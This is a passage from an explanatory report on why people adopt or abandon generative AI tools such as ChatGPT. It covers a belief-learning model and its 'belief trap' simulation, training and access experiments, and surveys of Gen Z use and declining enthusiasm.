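Suppose that ChatGPT's true value to two people is 2 and a search engine's is 1, but both people start out believing that ChatGPT is worth 0, with an uncertainty of 4. The fast learner's signals have a noise of 4, so *w* is 4 ÷ (4 + 4), or one half. The slow learner's signals have a noise of 12, so *w* is 4 ÷ (4 + 12), or one quarter. In the model, the chance that a person chooses ChatGPT next time is e^b ÷ (e^b + e^1), where b is the value the person believes ChatGPT has and 1 is the search engine's value.

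| | Fast learner's belief | Chance of choosing ChatGPT | Slow learner's belief | Chance of choosing ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before trying it | 0 | 27% | 0 | 27% |
| After one typical result | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 38% |
| After three typical results | 1.5 | 62% | 1 | 50% |
| After one unlucky result instead | 0 | 27% | −0.4 | 20% |

The slow learner needs three typical results to reach the belief that the fast learner reaches after one. An equally unlucky first try (one standard deviation below average) leaves the fast learner's belief unchanged but discourages the slow learner. "Slow" here means having noisier signals, not being less intelligent. A person's signals may be noisy because the answers they get vary more, or because they find it harder to tell good answers from bad ones.

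Ma and colleagues fitted the model to Americans' browsing records from ChatGPT's first six months. Of 11,752 people, 1,386 used ChatGPT, and the estimates cover the 1,344 who used it at least twice. People with no college education, non-white people and those with weaker English gained more from each use but updated their beliefs more slowly. Men, younger people and those whose jobs involve more tasks suited to AI also gained more, and they updated their beliefs faster.

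The gains are relative to a search engine, which may explain the first result. People who find it hard to search, compare web pages and piece an answer together have more to gain from a tool that answers directly than people who do this easily and already get good results from Google.

The findings on gains are more reliable than those on learning speed. When Ma and colleagues treated age as a continuous number instead of three groups, the difference in learning speed by education almost disappeared. The result for English reversed, with people who had better English learning more slowly. The difference in learning speed by race and all three findings on gains kept their direction in every version of the analysis.

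The measures are indirect, too. The researchers inferred value from how often people ended up choosing ChatGPT over a search engine, not from what it did for them. "English" means the share of a person's earlier searches that were in English, so a fluent bilingual who often searches in Spanish counts as having weaker English. The model also assumes everyone starts with the same belief. If one group was more sceptical at first, that scepticism could appear in the results as slow learning.

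The biggest limitation for this question is that the estimates leave out everyone who never tried ChatGPT and the 42 people who tried it once and didn't return.

### The belief trap

A person who has a few bad results may go back to a search engine and so never get the good results that would change their mind. Ma and colleagues call this a belief trap. They simulated 10,000 possible histories for each of two imaginary people. The slow learner was a non-white woman aged 35 to 47 with no college education, no searches in English and a job with no exposure to AI. The fast learner was a young white man with a college education, the best English and the job most exposed to AI. Each had 16 occasions a day to choose between ChatGPT and a search engine.

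The woman was far more likely than the man to be trapped after a year, even when the researchers gave ChatGPT the same true value for both. Using ChatGPT 200 to 400 times at the start lowered her risk to about the man's. Reading news about ChatGPT at the usual rate would have taken two to four years to have the same effect.

Few non-users would persist for 200 to 400 uses, but most wouldn't need to. The model divides people into two hidden classes, which differ for reasons unrelated to age, education or any other measured characteristic. The woman and man in the simulation both belong to the slower class, which makes up only about 21% of users. The published estimates imply that experience counts as much as starting belief after about 145 uses for the woman and about eight for the man. If the same woman belonged to the larger class, it would take three or four uses.

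Most people may learn a good deal from a handful of tries, while a minority would learn little even from a dozen. This is a reason to let newcomers practise on several tasks of their own rather than show them one impressive example. Tasks whose results they can easily check, such as shortening a letter they wrote, should also give clearer signals than questions about unfamiliar subjects.

More experience doesn't always lead to more use. In the model, people's beliefs approach the true value, which is low for some people. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) followed staff at an American state's transport department who tried Microsoft's Copilot. They rated it as less useful after the pilot than before, probably because they had expected too much, but their trust in it and their intention to use it hardly changed.

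### Trials of training and access

The best way to find out what changes non-users' minds is to give training or access to a randomly chosen group of them and see who still uses the tools months later. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have done parts of this.

Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, gave 164 law students an exam on spotting legal issues. Some had no AI, some could use a chatbot, and some could use one after about ten minutes of training. The training raised use from 26% to 41%. Trained students also scored 0.27 grade points, about a third of a letter grade, higher than untrained students with access. This fits the Danish finding that workers who hold back often say they need training. Still, most trained students did not use the chatbot, and the study measured use only in that exam.

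A tutorial and a tool built into the task may do more. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants had a guided tutorial and an assistant on the same page as their task. Overall, 84% used the assistant, including 81% of the less educated and 86% of the more educated, a much smaller education gap than in the general population. In the 2023 German experiment, by contrast, about three quarters of the people with the least schooling avoided a task that required an unfamiliar chatbot. But everyone who had the built-in assistant also had the tutorial, so we can't tell from the 2026 experiment how much the tutorial contributed.

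Neither study shows whether people went on using AI afterwards, though *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports how likely participants said they were to use it in future. Those who followed a structured procedure for working with Copilot gave an average rating of 4.02, compared with 4.16 for those who used it as they liked, a difference that could easily be chance.

Two workplace experiments tracked use for longer after giving people access. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) studied customer service agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, who could choose whether to use AI suggestions in each chat. They used them in about 22% of chats, and their daily use rose during the trial. Newer agents and those with lower customer ratings used the suggestions more, perhaps because they had more to gain. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), about 37% of the workers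 randomly given access to Copilot used it each week in the final two months. Access alone was therefore enough to make a sizeable minority regular users, but not most.

Telling people about the benefits of generative AI seems to increase use less than training or access does. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that showing workers expert estimates of time savings changed their beliefs but not their use.

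None of these experiments recruited people who had never used generative AI and checked months later whether they had kept it up. Three trials in progress or awaiting results should come closer:

- Alfaro (2026), in *Moving Laggards*, registered a trial with about 10,000 employees of a large European bank. It compares short training sessions, emails with suggested uses, both and neither. It looks separately at staff who have access to AI but haven't made it part of their work, and it checks whether use continues in weeks five to eight. Three of the investigators work for OpenAI, which supplies the tools, and the main outcome is the number of messages sent, which can rise without anyone benefiting.
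- Balmaceda and Ronconi (2025), in *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs*, offer a course to half of a group of people with very small businesses, and compare the two halves' use of generative AI after six months.
- *AI Adoption* covers 300 to 400 small and medium-sized firms, all of which attend a half-day workshop. Some then get a year's free access to paid tools, and some also get consulting. Because every firm attends the workshop, the trial can test the free access but not the workshop.

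The closest evidence on older people is about earlier technology. *Effectiveness of Interventions for Addressing Digital Exclusion in Older Adults* describes an American trial with 97 people aged 65 and over in rural areas. Some of them had three months of individual training at home. At six months, trained and untrained people used technology at similar rates, but the trained group's use grew more after that. If training in generative AI works as slowly, an experiment that ends after a few weeks would miss its effect.

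### People who stop or cut back

Surveys that count only current users can't show how many people have stopped. If 10% of adults start using a chatbot and 4% give up, the share of users rises by 6 points, and the 4% are counted with people who never tried one. Many people stopped using the internet in its early years. In 2002, Pew found that 17% of Americans who were offline had once been online.

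Generation Z, born between 1997 and 2012, would be a likely place to see use of generative AI fall, because so many of them have already tried it. Gallup's *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs* reports that in early 2026, 51% of Americans aged 14 to 29 used it at least weekly and 19% never did. A year earlier, 47% used it at least weekly, according to Semafor's *American Gen Zers are growing more uneasy about AI* (2026), and 21% never did. Use therefore held steady or grew slightly.

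Their feelings changed much more. The share who felt excited about AI fell 14 points to 22%, and the share who felt angry rose 9 points to 31%. Even among daily users, excitement fell 18 points. Among those who never use AI, 59% were angry. The share of young people who thought AI could help them work faster fell 10 points to 56%, but this doesn't seem to have made them use it less. Many may feel they have to keep up, since about half of school pupils expect to need AI in their studies or jobs.

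Some people may also have stopped without changing the Gallup totals, if about as many others started. The blog post *No, everyone is not using AI for everything* (yegg, 2026) says adoption in this generation has "all but stalled" and concludes that many people are deliberately limiting their use. The figures are better evidence of a stall than of deliberate limits. The post also cites a Searchlight Institute survey in which 58% of Americans had used or tried AI tools, but about half of those did so once a month or less. Some of these infrequent users may be limiting their use deliberately, while others may have little to ask.

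Two headlines for a July 2026 news report suggest a much sharper retreat from AI, but neither is good evidence of one, because they attach the same number to different claims. The headline of *Has the AI novelty worn off?* (Nield, 2026) reports a 31% fall in heavy daily use over the past year, based on a survey by the publisher Future. The headline that appears when people share the article reports that 31% of people are "ditching AI" for human interaction. The first compares use in two years, and the second counts people with a particular preference. One number could happen to fit both, but more likely one headline is wrong.

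The first claim also wouldn't mean that 31% of people had stopped. If the share of heavy daily users fell by about 30%, from 20% to 14%, only 6% of people would have left the group, and they might still use AI every week. Other surveys show no sign of a general collapse. Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of Americans who think they interact with AI at least several times a day rose from 27% in August 2024 to 36% in February 2026. That question covers all kinds of AI, so the rise is only indirect evidence about chatbots.

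### Does the novelty wear off?

Curiosity seems to fade, but use tends to settle at a lower level rather than disappear. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* attributes some early Copilot use to introductory training and workers' desire to try something new. Once these effects had passed, weekly use held steady. At Alibaba, use kept rising, and in American households, average browsing time on ChatGPT grew even as many newcomers joined.

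Gottfried and colleagues found that 25% of American chatbot users enjoy using them "not too much" or not at all, while 61% say chatbots help their productivity at least a little. Novelty was one of the two main attractions for the first users, but usefulness is probably a bigger reason people keep using them.

Many users, however, place little value on generative AI. *What is Generative AI Worth?* asked how much people would have to be paid to give it up. The average was $124.50 in March 2026, but the median was only $11.40, up from $3.40 the previous July. The study's totals imply that these are monthly amounts, so half of users would give up generative AI for a month for $11.40 or less. A price rise or a few bad answers might be enough to make some of them stop using it.
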